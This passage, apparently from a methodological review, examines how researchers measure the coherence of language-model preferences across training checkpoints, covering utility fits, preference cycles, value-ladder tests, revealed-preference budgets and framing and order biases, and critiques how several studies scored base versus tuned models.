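If this predicts the later checkpoint's held-out choices as well as a new fit does, the stage changed how firmly the model chooses but not what it prefers. From Faint to Firm, c is about 5. If the new fit does clearly better, some outcomes have changed order in the model's ranking, and the researcher can look up which ones.

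### Scores for released models

Nutter and colleagues measured μ-decisiveness for several models before modifying them. The last column below gives the standard deviation s that corresponds to each score, assuming bell-shaped utilities.

| Model | μ-decisiveness | Implied spread of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 84.8 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B) | 67.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 1.6 |
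| OLMo 3 32B Instruct, final | 61.3 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think, final | 33.2 | 0.6 |

Only OLMo 3 has results for the intermediate training stages. Nutter and colleagues tested the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints on the Instruct branch, and the same stages plus two points during reinforcement learning on the Think branch. They plot the score at each checkpoint but print exact values only for the two finished models. Readers can use the printed values to compare those two models, but not to separate the effects of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues did not score the unmodified base checkpoint in this experiment, so the plotted curves start after SFT and can't show its effect.

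There is good reason to doubt that the 28-point gap between the finished models shows that training on long reasoning makes preferences weaker or less orderly. Nutter and colleagues also tested beliefs by having the models complete sentences such as "Is penicillin real or fictional? It is" and comparing the probabilities of the two possible endings. The final Instruct model gave real people, places and things an average probability of 94 per cent of being real. The final Think model gave them 77 per cent, and that figure rose after training on documents full of invented companies. The lower figure is unlikely to reflect serious doubt about whether things like penicillin exist. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the cause is OLMo's chat format and its use of thinking tokens, and on the Think branch they rely only on comparisons within a checkpoint.

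This warning is about the belief test, but it probably extends to preferences. The preference test also relies on next-token probabilities, and a Think checkpoint may put so much probability on starting to reason that almost none is left for the two answers. Low label probabilities were common in the belief test even outside OLMo. The two endings together typically had less than 5 per cent of the probability in four of the seven question wordings for Qwen3-14B and five of the seven for Llama 3.3 70B. Sampled answers gave the same overall pattern there, so a small share doesn't by itself invalidate the results. Still, a fair comparison of the OLMo branches would switch off the Think model's reasoning, set a minimum for the label probabilities, and check whether the 33.2 still holds.

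The scores don't follow model size either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 17 points lower than Llama 3.3 70B despite having about four times as many parameters, though it uses only 13 billion of them for any one token. The models differ in pretraining data, architecture and post-training, so the table can't show which of these matters.

### One base model, two kinds of post-training

A comparison that holds the base model fixed looks more promising. Nutter and colleagues took Qwen3-14B-Base, the base version of the Qwen3-14B in the table, and post-trained it themselves on about 200,000 examples. They needed it as a control for their own experiments. Averaged over two runs, its μ-decisiveness was 17.6, against 65.3 for the released model. One could conclude that a small amount of post-training leaves preferences faint and that the rest of a full post-training run makes them firm. But the amount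 of post-training is far from the only difference:

- The control first went through another 27 million tokens of educational web text, which the released model did not.
- Its post-training was SFT alone, with no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Nutter and colleagues say that they could not have replicated the official recipe.
- The examples came from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets. Half were instruction-following chat, a quarter science and a quarter software engineering.
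- The examples contained no written reasoning, whereas the released Qwen3-14B can reason before it answers.
- The control is much weaker at following instructions. It scores 45 per cent on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as length limits, while the released model scores 82 per cent with reasoning on.

The last difference matters for the measurement because making a forced choice requires following an instruction. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the control scores 19.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that some of its answers were unusable or that it strongly favoured certain letters, and either problem could also lower its μ-decisiveness.

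A score of 17.6 may mean little, because a model with no preferences could score about as high. If a model always answers "A" and sees each pair once, with the two outcomes in random order, it chooses between them at random. With 12,500 comparisons, each of the 500 outcomes appears in about 50, and some are chosen more often than others by chance. These chance differences become differences in fitted utility. For random pairings, the fitted utilities would have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which gives a μ-decisiveness of about 16. Adaptive pairing could push the score higher, since later rounds mostly compare outcomes with similar fitted utilities and do little to correct early chance differences.

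This shows that zero is the wrong baseline, though it doesn't prove that the control has no preferences. Nutter and colleagues randomise the order of the options and note that their confidence intervals don't correct for order effects. Asking each pair in both orders would bring the always-A model back to 0. Researchers who can't do this can run the same fit on simulated always-A answers and report the result as the baseline.

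The comparison also lacks its most important number, the score of Qwen3-14B-Base. Without it, we can't tell whether training on the 200,000 examples raised μ-decisiveness to 17.6 or lowered it from a higher score. It may have lowered it, since fine-tuning often reduces the score. The comparison does show that models with the same pretraining can have very different scores, so pretraining alone does not determine μ-decisiveness.

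### Whether the fitted utilities guide action

If a training stage improves the fit on the same pairs, in both orders and beyond what sharpening explains, the model's answers to forced-choice questions have become easier to summarise with a utility function. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests the further inference that the model has become more like an agent that pursues its preferences, and finds no support for it.

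The study covers seven instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1. It fits a Thurstonian ranking for each model in each of four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Across the 28 fits, held-out accuracy averages 0.944 and never falls below 0.889, so the preferences are very coherent by the usual standard.

The behavioural test uses outcomes as prizes in a writing competition. The model enters an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical incident or a translation from Chinese, and the prompt includes a promise that a sponsor will fund a particular outcome if the entry wins. Each prompt has two versions that differ only in this outcome, which comes from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three language models then compare the two texts in both orders, without seeing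 the promise, and the majority decides which is better.

If utilities worked as incentives, models should write better texts when offered prizes with higher utility. Over 8,400 pairs of texts, the one written for the higher-utility prize was better 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the higher-utility prize.

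The study's controls suggest that the judges can tell good writing from bad and that the models don't always write as well as they can. Text written under a prompt that stressed the competition's importance and urged the model to do well won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent. The models also responded to some prizes. Text written when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against text written with no cause attached. But the study picked causes that the models had probably learned to avoid in post-training, so this result may reflect safety training rather than the fitted utilities.

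Mazeika and colleagues report contrary evidence. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire, and checked whether each model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They could also predict utilities from the internal activations of larger models with a linear formula, so the ranking isn't purely an artefact of how the options are presented.

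These results are compatible. Naming a painting is still a choice between outcomes, just without the letters A and B. Writing a better essay to bring about an outcome requires the preference to affect how well the model does something else. The utilities seem to carry over to the first kind of task but not the second. This fits earlier work cited in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, in which preferences predicted which charities models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The null result covers only short writing tasks with a hypothetical sponsor, and a model might reasonably give no weight to a promise that nobody will keep. Long tasks in which the model's actions have visible consequences could turn out differently.

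If held-out accuracy rose from 0.85 after SFT to 0.94 after DPO, it would show that DPO made forced choices more orderly, but it wouldn't show that behaviour had become more goal-directed. All seven models in the study already have that level of accuracy, and their preferences still had no detectable effect on how well they wrote.

The high accuracy also depends on which outcomes are compared. Three of the four domains describe numbers of lives saved, so a simple rule like "more lives are better" may predict many of the choices. The 0.944 accuracy therefore can't serve as a benchmark for a lineage tested on 500 unrelated outcomes.

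Claiming that a training stage makes a model pursue its preferences would require running the behavioural test at each checkpoint. The test can start at SFT, because a base model may not write a competition entry at all. The effort control also has to run at every checkpoint. Otherwise, a later checkpoint that responds more to anything in its prompt could seem to have acquired stronger motives. The prizes should be outcomes that every checkpoint ranks in the same third, so that a change in ranking doesn't change the test.

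The sample also needs to be large. The study judged 1,200 pairs of texts per model. With 1,200 pairs at each of two checkpoints, a researcher would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in win rate of about 6 percentage points. For the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference, they would need about 4,400 pairs per checkpoint, before allowing for ties.

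## Testing for preference cycles and order reversals

A utility fit scores all of a checkpoint's choices together, so it doesn't show which choices contradict each other. Researchers can look for contradictions directly, either by searching for cycles among three outcomes or by checking whether improving an option ever makes the model less likely to choose it. The second kind of test produced the largest published gap between a base model and its finished version, but much of that gap may come from how the researchers scored the two models.

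### Counting cycles

The basic method is to check every set of three outcomes and count how many produce a cycle in the model's choices, such as choosing a clinic over a park, the park over a library and the library over the clinic. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples on average (two of the eight possible patterns), which is the baseline for any reported cycle rate.

If a checkpoint has answered every pair, there is a shortcut. Each triple without a cycle contains exactly one outcome that beats the other two, and an outcome with w wins plays that role in w(w − 1)/2 triples. With n outcomes, the number of cycles is therefore

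n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2,

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used form 20,708,500 triples, of which coin tosses would turn about 5.2 million into cycles.

Researchers can count cycles in the model's majority choices or in single sampled answers. Suppose the model picks the clinic over the park with probability p, the park over the library with probability q, and the library over the clinic with probability r. One answer per pair then gives a cycle with probability

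pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r).

The rate of cycles in sampled choices falls as choices get firmer, even if the ranking stays the same, which is why the invented Faint checkpoint had more sampled cycles than Firm. Counting cycles in majority choices avoids this problem if the majorities are calculated from label probabilities. If they are estimated from a few samples per pair, the majority for a close pair depends on chance. A comparison of stages should report both the sampled and the majority cycle rates.

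Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples at random and found that the probability of a cycle drops sharply as models get larger, to below 1 per cent for the largest. They report no rate for base models.

### Why a low cycle rate is weak evidence

A very crude ranking is enough to keep the rate of cycles below 1 per cent, so a rate that low does not show that a model has a nearly complete ranking. Suppose a model sorts 500 outcomes into five groups of 100, from terrible to excellent. It always prefers an outcome from a better group and chooses at random within a group. A cycle requires all three outcomes in a triple to come from the same group, because otherwise at least one of them beats both of the others or loses to both. Only 3.9 per cent of triples come from a single group, and a quarter of those are cycles, which gives a rate just under 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes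 both an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth and the gift of a kayak, so coarse sorting should settle many of the comparisons.

Transitivity is even easier to satisfy when the options are simple. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* covers twelve models that chose between financial assets, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and a test that every model passes can't show differences between training stages. However, moving an option within the menu or adding a clearly worse third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one asset to another.

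Testing for majority cycles also ignores strength of preference. Suppose a model picks the clinic over the park 90 per cent of the time, the park over the library 90 per cent of the time, and the clinic over the library only 55 per cent of the time. These preferences don't form a cycle, but the last number looks far too low. Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out by requiring that, if i beats j and j beats k at least half the time, the rate at which i beats k is at least the larger of those two rates.

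Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person to sacrifice to a runaway car. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings. In nearly all cases, the average shortfall from the condition was larger than noise around a single ranking would produce, and it remained significant when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. Some violations were cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

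Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain such choices, whatever the noise, but their test assumes that the noise is the same for every item. Mazeika and colleagues' utility fit gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity without any cycle. Suppose the clinic has a mean utility of 1 and the park 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the library has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 3. The clinic beats the park 92 per cent of the time and the park narrowly beats the library, but the clinic beats the library only 64 per cent of the time. The test therefore rejects a single ranking with uniform noise, and only the majority cycles are also evidence against a ranking whose noise varies by outcome.

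Chawla and colleagues prefer the explanation that a model mixes several rankings, each of them consistent. For example, a model might adopt one of three personas at random before each answer. One ranks clinic, park, library; another park, library, clinic; and the third library, clinic, park. Each persona is transitive, but the pooled choices favour the clinic over the park, the park over the library and the library over the clinic, each by two to one. If SFT made one persona dominant, the cycle would disappear even though each persona's ranking stayed the same.

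This would be a good hypothesis to test on a lineage, but Chawla and colleagues list only one version of OLMo 3 7B. They estimate its effective number of rankings at 2.4 for the car dilemmas, 1.0 for half-lives and 4.9 for city populations. The last figure should be treated with caution because city populations have correct answers, so several rankings there are more likely to reflect patchy knowledge or answering habits than competing values. The method also became less reliable in tests on simulated data when there were five rankings to recover.

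### The value-ladder test

Ajayi and colleagues made the test harder by constructing outcomes whose order is hardly in dispute. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, varying a single property of each. In one of the resulting seven-step ladders, a person feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes at step 1, is happy for ten minutes at step 4 (the original outcome), and feels happier than ever before at step 7.

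OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders. For a ladder to pass, the model had to choose the higher step in at least 95 per cent of direct comparisons and put all seven steps in the right order after they were shuffled. It also judged whether neighbouring steps differed only in the intended property. This last check was lenient, because the researchers kept 115 ladders with inconclusive results as well as the only 9 that passed outright. After all three checks, 100 ladders remained.

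The model compares each step of each ladder with the same 30 statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. It answers every pair 20 times, ten in each order, which gives the step's win rate against that statement. A ladder's seven win rates against one statement form a curve, and each model produces 3,000 curves. Since more happiness is better than less, the win rate against the alligator statement shouldn't fall as the happiness increases. For GLM-4.5, it fell from step 3 to step 4 and again from step 6 to step 7.

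Ajayi and colleagues summarise the curves in four ways:

- **Strict monotonicity** is the share of curves that never fall. A flat curve passes, and a curve with one tiny dip fails.
- **Isotonic fit** is the R² of the closest curve that moves in only one direction. The researchers fit a rising and a falling curve and keep the better fit, so a curve that falls steadily can also score 1.
- **The trend test** (Jonckheere–Terpstra) gives the share of curves with a statistically significant rise. It is one-sided, so falling curves don't count.
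- **The held-out test** fits a regression to 80 per cent of a ladder's pairs, using the step number and the comparison statement, and predicts the choices in the rest. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that a trial in which the model chose the ladder statement gets a higher prediction than one in which it didn't. The researchers then shuffle the step numbers 200 times to see how much of the score depends on them.

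Across 16 model configurations, strict monotonicity averaged only 59.5 per cent, although the isotonic fit averaged 0.932 and 95.1 per cent of ladders passed the held-out test. The models could tell which steps were better, since in direct comparisons between two steps of the same ladder they chose the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues therefore argue that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

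Many of the failures are milder than a cycle, though. If a model chooses step 3 over the alligator 80 per cent of the time but step 4 over the alligator only 70 per cent of the time, it still prefers both steps to the alligator. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, but the model's majority choices don't form a cycle. A cycle requires the win rate to fall below 50 per cent, so that the model prefers step 3 to the alligator, the alligator to step 4, and step 4 to step 3.

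The differences between topics are also based on only a few ladders. With reasoning off, average strict monotonicity was 38 per cent for personal freedom (three ladders), 40 per cent for religion (one ladder) and 68 per cent for life and species (four ladders). Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, but with so few ladders, a few oddly worded steps could account for much of the difference.

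### GLM-4.5 before and after post-training

The study includes one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, and its finished version with reasoning off and on.

| Measure | Base | Finished, reasoning off | Finished, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | 10.1% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Isotonic fit | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Significant upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Ladders that pass the held-out test | 99% | 98% | 93% |
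| Held-out AUC | 0.794 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| AUC with shuffled steps | 0.592 | 0.698 | 0.693 |

On the study's website, Ajayi and colleagues say that more post-training and more reasoning seem to make models more coherent. The 69-point gap in the first row fits the claim about post-training. But the base model does slightly better than the finished one on the isotonic fit, the trend test and the share of ladders that pass the held-out test.

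The base model's low score is more likely to come from small dips in curves that mostly rise than from a strong trend in the wrong direction, which is the explanation in the paper's supplement. The supplement can't be right if the trend figures are correct, because the one-sided test found significant rises in 87.4 per cent of the base model's curves, the second-highest share of all 16 configurations. Small dips lower the score sharply because a curve is strictly monotonic only if all six moves from one step to the next go the right way. If the moves were independent, a score of 10.1 per cent would mean that 68 per cent of them went the right way, and a score of 79.5 per cent would mean that 96 per cent did.

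The two models also went through different scoring. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by the log-probabilities of its answers, and the finished model by its choices at temperature 0. Consider this curve of probabilities:

0.51, 0.55, 0.54, 0.60, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74.

The curve fails strict monotonicity because 0.54 is lower than 0.55, although its isotonic fit is 0.999. A model with the same probabilities that always gave the more likely answer would choose the ladder statement every time, so its curve would be 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and would pass.

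Position bias doesn't change the conclusion in this case. Suppose the probabilities are 0.15 higher when the ladder statement comes first and 0.15 lower when it comes second. At temperature 0, the model chooses the ladder statement at every step when it comes first, but only from step 5 onwards when it comes second. Averaged over the two orders, the curve is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, which also passes.

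Within one order, always taking the likelier answer can only help a curve pass. It makes some unequal values equal but never reverses any. (Averaging two orders allows exceptions.)

So the scoring probably put the base model at a disadvantage, perhaps a very large one. This is an inference from the published method, since Ajayi and colleagues don't report scoring either model the other way. But other results in the study also suggest that flat curves raise strict monotonicity, which is a flaw in a measure of coherence because a model shouldn't score higher for responding less to improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on has the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but the lowest share of significant trends, 58.0 per cent, and a notably flat average curve. Across the 16 configurations, strict monotonicity and the share of significant trends correlate at about −0.54.

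Sharpening alone could also explain much of the rise in held-out AUC from 0.794 to 0.942, because firmer choices are easier to predict. When choices are close to even, no prediction can do well. Even someone who knew the seven probabilities in the example exactly would reach an AUC of only 0.60.

The GLM-4.5 result doesn't distinguish a mixture of personas from ordinary sensitivity to wording. Ajayi and colleagues also conclude on their website that it strongly supports the view of base models as mixtures of many personas from which post-training selects. But mixing coherent personas can't by itself cause dips in win rate on a ladder, which are the failures this test detects. If every persona's win rate rises or stays level from step to step, so does any fixed weighted average of them. Mixing can create cycles among three outcomes, as in the village example. For a mixture to produce the dips,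 either some personas must be incoherent themselves, or the wording of a step must change which persona answers.

### Rescoring the ladders

Scoring both models in the same way would settle how much of the gap is real. It would take three steps:

1. Convert the base model's probabilities to choices. In each order, replace every probability above one half with 1 and every one below it with 0, then average the orders and recompute strict monotonicity. This needs no new model runs if the researchers kept the probabilities for each order.
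2. Read the finished model's label probabilities with reasoning off, and compare its raw curves with the base model's. Strict monotonicity would be too harsh here, since a drop from 0.9991 to 0.9990 would fail. A better rule is to convert the probabilities to log-odds and count only dips larger than, say, a tenth of the curve's total rise. Multiplying all the log-odds by the same factor leaves this count unchanged, so simple sharpening can't improve it. In the example above, the dip is about 4 per cent of the rise.
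3. Report flat curves separately from rising ones in every comparison.

If the base model's score in step 1 jumps to nearly 80 per cent, the scoring explains most of the gap. If the score stays far lower and step 2 also shows more large dips in the base model, post-training did make the choices more orderly. The test should be inexpensive, since the original base-model run cost about $228. Testing GLM-4.5 still wouldn't show which stage was responsible, so the same procedure would be more informative on Tülu 3 or OLMo 3.

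The trend test needs some care in a rerun because it works on counts of trials, and a log-probability isn't a count. The base model's 87.4 per cent therefore depends on how the researchers converted log-probabilities to counts. Ajayi and colleagues also never measured how often the base model prefers the higher of two steps in a direct comparison, because they had no suitable hardware. That number would show whether the base model recognises the order of the steps.

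### A thinking mode is not a training stage

Claims about reasoning and coherence can refer to a training stage, which changes the weights, or to a thinking mode, which doesn't.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models with thinking consistently complied better with four axioms of expected utility theory. For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a violation if the model changed its choice or said that it couldn't compare the options. For transitivity, they looked for inconsistent choices among three options. For continuity, they offered $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five. The model should switch options only once. For independence, they added the same third possibility to two gambles and checked whether the preference between them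 reversed.

For Qwen3, Tak and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same model, so the difference shows the effect of the mode. For OLMo 3, they compared the Think and Instruct models, which went through different post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of deliberation, although they described it that way. In a separate task about gambles with unknown odds, the Instruct model mostly followed the order in which the options appeared. If it did the same here, its completeness score would be lower whether or not it could think first.

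The continuity and independence tests also measure something narrower than coherent preferences. Their prompts tell the model to maximise its monetary gain, so the right answers follow from arithmetic, which written reasoning helps with. The completeness and transitivity tests leave more room for the model's own preferences, but they accept "Indifferent" as an answer, so a model that was indifferent between everything would satisfy both axioms.

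The ladder results are less favourable to thinking in at least one model, since switching it on lowered GLM-4.5's strict monotonicity by nearly nine points. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, because long reasoning can vary between runs even at temperature 0, which would produce more win rates between 0 and 1 and so more room for small dips.

Researchers can separate the effect of thinking from the effect of training stage by testing each checkpoint in OLMo 3's Think lineage with thinking on and off. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints with thinking off shows how DPO changed the model's direct answers. Comparing the two modes at one checkpoint shows the effect of thinking at that stage. If thinking helps more after reinforcement learning than before it, that stage taught the model to use its reasoning better, whether or not its direct answers also changed.

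### Choices from budgets

Economists have a stricter test for choices with prices. The model gets a budget and a price for each good, and chooses how much of each to buy. If it buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it reveals a preference for the one it bought. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids contradictions between such choices, whether direct or through a chain of other bundles.

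Suppose a bench costs 1 and a tree costs 2, and the model spends a budget of 10 on 2 benches and 4 trees. The prices then swap, and it spends 10 on 4 benches and 2 trees. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 8, so the model has revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which violates GARP. By Afriat's theorem, which Andrews sets out, choices satisfy GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them.

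The usual score is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It is the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget so that the model's choices show no contradiction, given what it could have afforded with the scaled budgets. The CCEI is 0.8 in the example and 1 for consistent choices.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports this index for GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models over 25 decisions. All four scored significantly higher than 100 simulated agents that allocated their budgets at random. The random baseline is necessary because even random choices may rarely contradict each other when the budgets are few and easy. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in an earlier study, but that the study used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

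A high score can also come from a simple rule. A model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods satisfies GARP perfectly, whatever the goods are. If SFT taught a model to split its budget evenly, its score would rise to 1 without the model learning anything about what it prefers.

Nobody appears to have published a GARP test for each training stage of a language model. None of the language-model studies that Andrews reviews compares training stages, and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* compares different models. The Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 checkpoints could be used for a stage-by-stage test. It should use more than two goods and many random prices, and compare each checkpoint with both a random chooser and one that always splits its budget evenly.

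## Testing for framing, wording and order effects

Tests for cycles and budget violations compare choices between different options. An invariance test instead repeats one choice and changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, the wording of the question or an irrelevant remark from the user. Researchers have used these tests to compare base and tuned models since 2023, and more recently to compare the OLMo 3 checkpoints. They disagree about which stage matters, partly because factors other than invariance also affect the scores.

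### Order, prompt and frame consistency

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, define three scores in a study of choices between gambles. Let p be the share of trials in which a model picks a particular option, say the riskier one. For order consistency, they measure p with the riskier option first and again with it second. For prompt consistency, they measure p under three instructions, which ask for the choice alone, for one sentence of explanation, or for a brief mathematical explanation. In both cases the score is

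1 − average( highest p − lowest p ),

where the average runs over all the contexts in the test. A model that picks the riskier option 80 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second has an order consistency of 0.6.

Frame consistency compares a choice between gains with a choice between losses of the same size:

1 − average( | p(gain) − (1 − p(loss)) | ).

In the gain version of one of the study's three pairs, the model chooses between an 80 per cent chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. In the loss version, it chooses between an 80 per cent chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. The formula gives a higher score when the choice flips between versions, because the gamble averages $4,000, which is better than $3,500 as a gain and worse as a loss. A model that gambles 90 per cent of the time for gains and 30 per cent for losses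 takes the certain loss 70 per cent of the time, so its gap is |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.2 and its score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

However, losing money and winning money are different problems, not two descriptions of the same one, so a coherent agent doesn't have to flip its choice from one version to the other. The table applies the formula to this pair for five simple choosers.

| Chooser | Gambles for gains | Gambles for losses | Frame consistency |
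|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Takes sure gains, gambles over losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always picks the first option (here the gamble) | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The chooser that always avoids risk is coherent and scores 0. The one that takes sure gains but gambles over losses scores 1, though it shows a human bias made famous by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The last row, a model that always picks the first option, matters most for comparing training stages. Its choices don't depend on the frame, but it scores 0 in either order. Frame consistency can therefore rise when a stage reduces position bias, even if the model's response to gains and losses doesn't change. Averaging p over both orders before scoring removes this penalty, but it also makes the model indistinguishable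 from the coin, so it scores 1.

A true rewording keeps the final outcomes the same. The original gain question could be reworded as "You receive $5,000. Now choose between a 20 per cent chance of losing all of it and a certain loss of $1,500." The prospects are the same in both versions, so the model should gamble equally often in each. The right score for such a pair is 1 − |p(gain) − p(loss)|, where p(gain) and p(loss) are the probabilities that the model gambles in the gain and loss versions. The chooser that always avoids risk scores 1, and the one that gambles only over losses scores 0.

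Sampling noise lowers all of these scores. Ge and colleagues ask each question ten times. A model that picks each option half the time, whatever the order, will still give different counts in the two orders by chance, so its measured order consistency will average about 0.82. A model that picks one option 95 per cent of the time in both orders will average about 0.93. With three versions of the prompt, the figures are 0.74 and 0.90. Sharpening alone can therefore raise measured consistency by 0.1 or more. Reading the label probabilities instead of sampling answers avoids this problem.

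### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

The first evidence about training came from *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which compared three families of older base models with their tuned versions on three biases that psychologists have found in people.

The certainty effect is a clear violation of coherence. In one question, people choose between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. In another, both chances are multiplied by four, so the choice is between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Under expected utility theory, an agent that prefers the $4,000 option in the first question must also prefer it in the second, whatever its attitude to risk, but many people switch to the certain $3,000.

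The decoy effect is people's tendency, when choosing between two phones, to favour one of them once a third phone that is worse than it in every respect is added. The third phone shouldn't affect the choice between the first two. In tests for belief bias, the model judges whether an argument is logically valid, and its verdict shouldn't depend on whether the conclusion is believable.

Each score is how often the model gives the answer the bias favours when the biasing element is present, minus how often it gives that answer when the element is absent. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as the human one. In the table, the belief column covers invalid arguments, and the decoy column covers decoys that favour the more expensive product.

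| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias | Decoy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 | 0.24 | 0.55 | −0.13 |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| T5 11B (base) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 0.17 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias rose in all three families, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. Flan-T5 almost always chose the more expensive product even without a decoy, so a decoy could hardly raise that rate.

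Itzhak and colleagues attribute a separate increase to RLHF because it appeared in text-davinci-003 but not in text-davinci-002. This is weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI did not publish how else the two models differed.

The scoring method is less of a worry here than it was for GLM-4.5. Itzhak and colleagues scored the base models by the likelihood of each possible answer, corrected for answers the model favours regardless of the question, and scored the tuned models by the text they wrote. In a small check, scoring the tuned models with the same correction gave similar results.

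A bigger problem is that a base model can score near zero on a bias test because it ignores the content of the question. In the decoy test, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, so its choices hardly depended on any details of the options, relevant or irrelevant. Consistent with this, the GPT models' belief bias rose together with their accuracy on the logic problems until GPT-4, which was more accurate and less biased.

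A bias can stay hidden in a base model until the prompt includes examples of the question format. When Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated choices before the question, such as one between a white and a black shirt, base Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above Mistral Instruct's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low, so this may not be general.

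### Swapping the fine-tuning data

The 2023 comparison couldn't show whether tuning creates biases or reveals them. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, finetuned two base models, T5-11B and OLMo-7B (a predecessor of OLMo 3), using two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 contains multi-turn dialogues with an assistant. Flan contains more than a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format, and the researchers cut it from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

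They chose these models because tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions. The original Flan-T5 had a certainty effect of 0.17 and a belief bias on valid arguments of 0.50. The original tuned OLMo had −0.13 and −0.32. (Negative scores still count against invariance, since they mean that an irrelevant feature changed the answer.)

The experiment had two parts:

- **Different seeds.** They fine-tuned the same base model on the same data three times, changing only the random seed. This varies the order of the training examples and the starting values of the trained weights.
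- **Swapped data.** They also trained OLMo-7B on Flan and T5-11B on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. If biases follow the data, models tuned on the same dataset should resemble each other. If they follow pretraining, models with the same base should.

They scored every model on 32 biases, using 1,000 test cases each for 30 of them, and treated the 32 scores as the model's profile. Profiles grouped better by base model than by dataset. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model is closer to its own group than to the other, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other teams had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations.

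So pretraining explains more of the profile than the choice of instruction data does. But a silhouette of 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a lot. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, and the experiment covers only SFT.

The framing scores from the individual runs show both the pattern and the noise.

| Base model | Tuning data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
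|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
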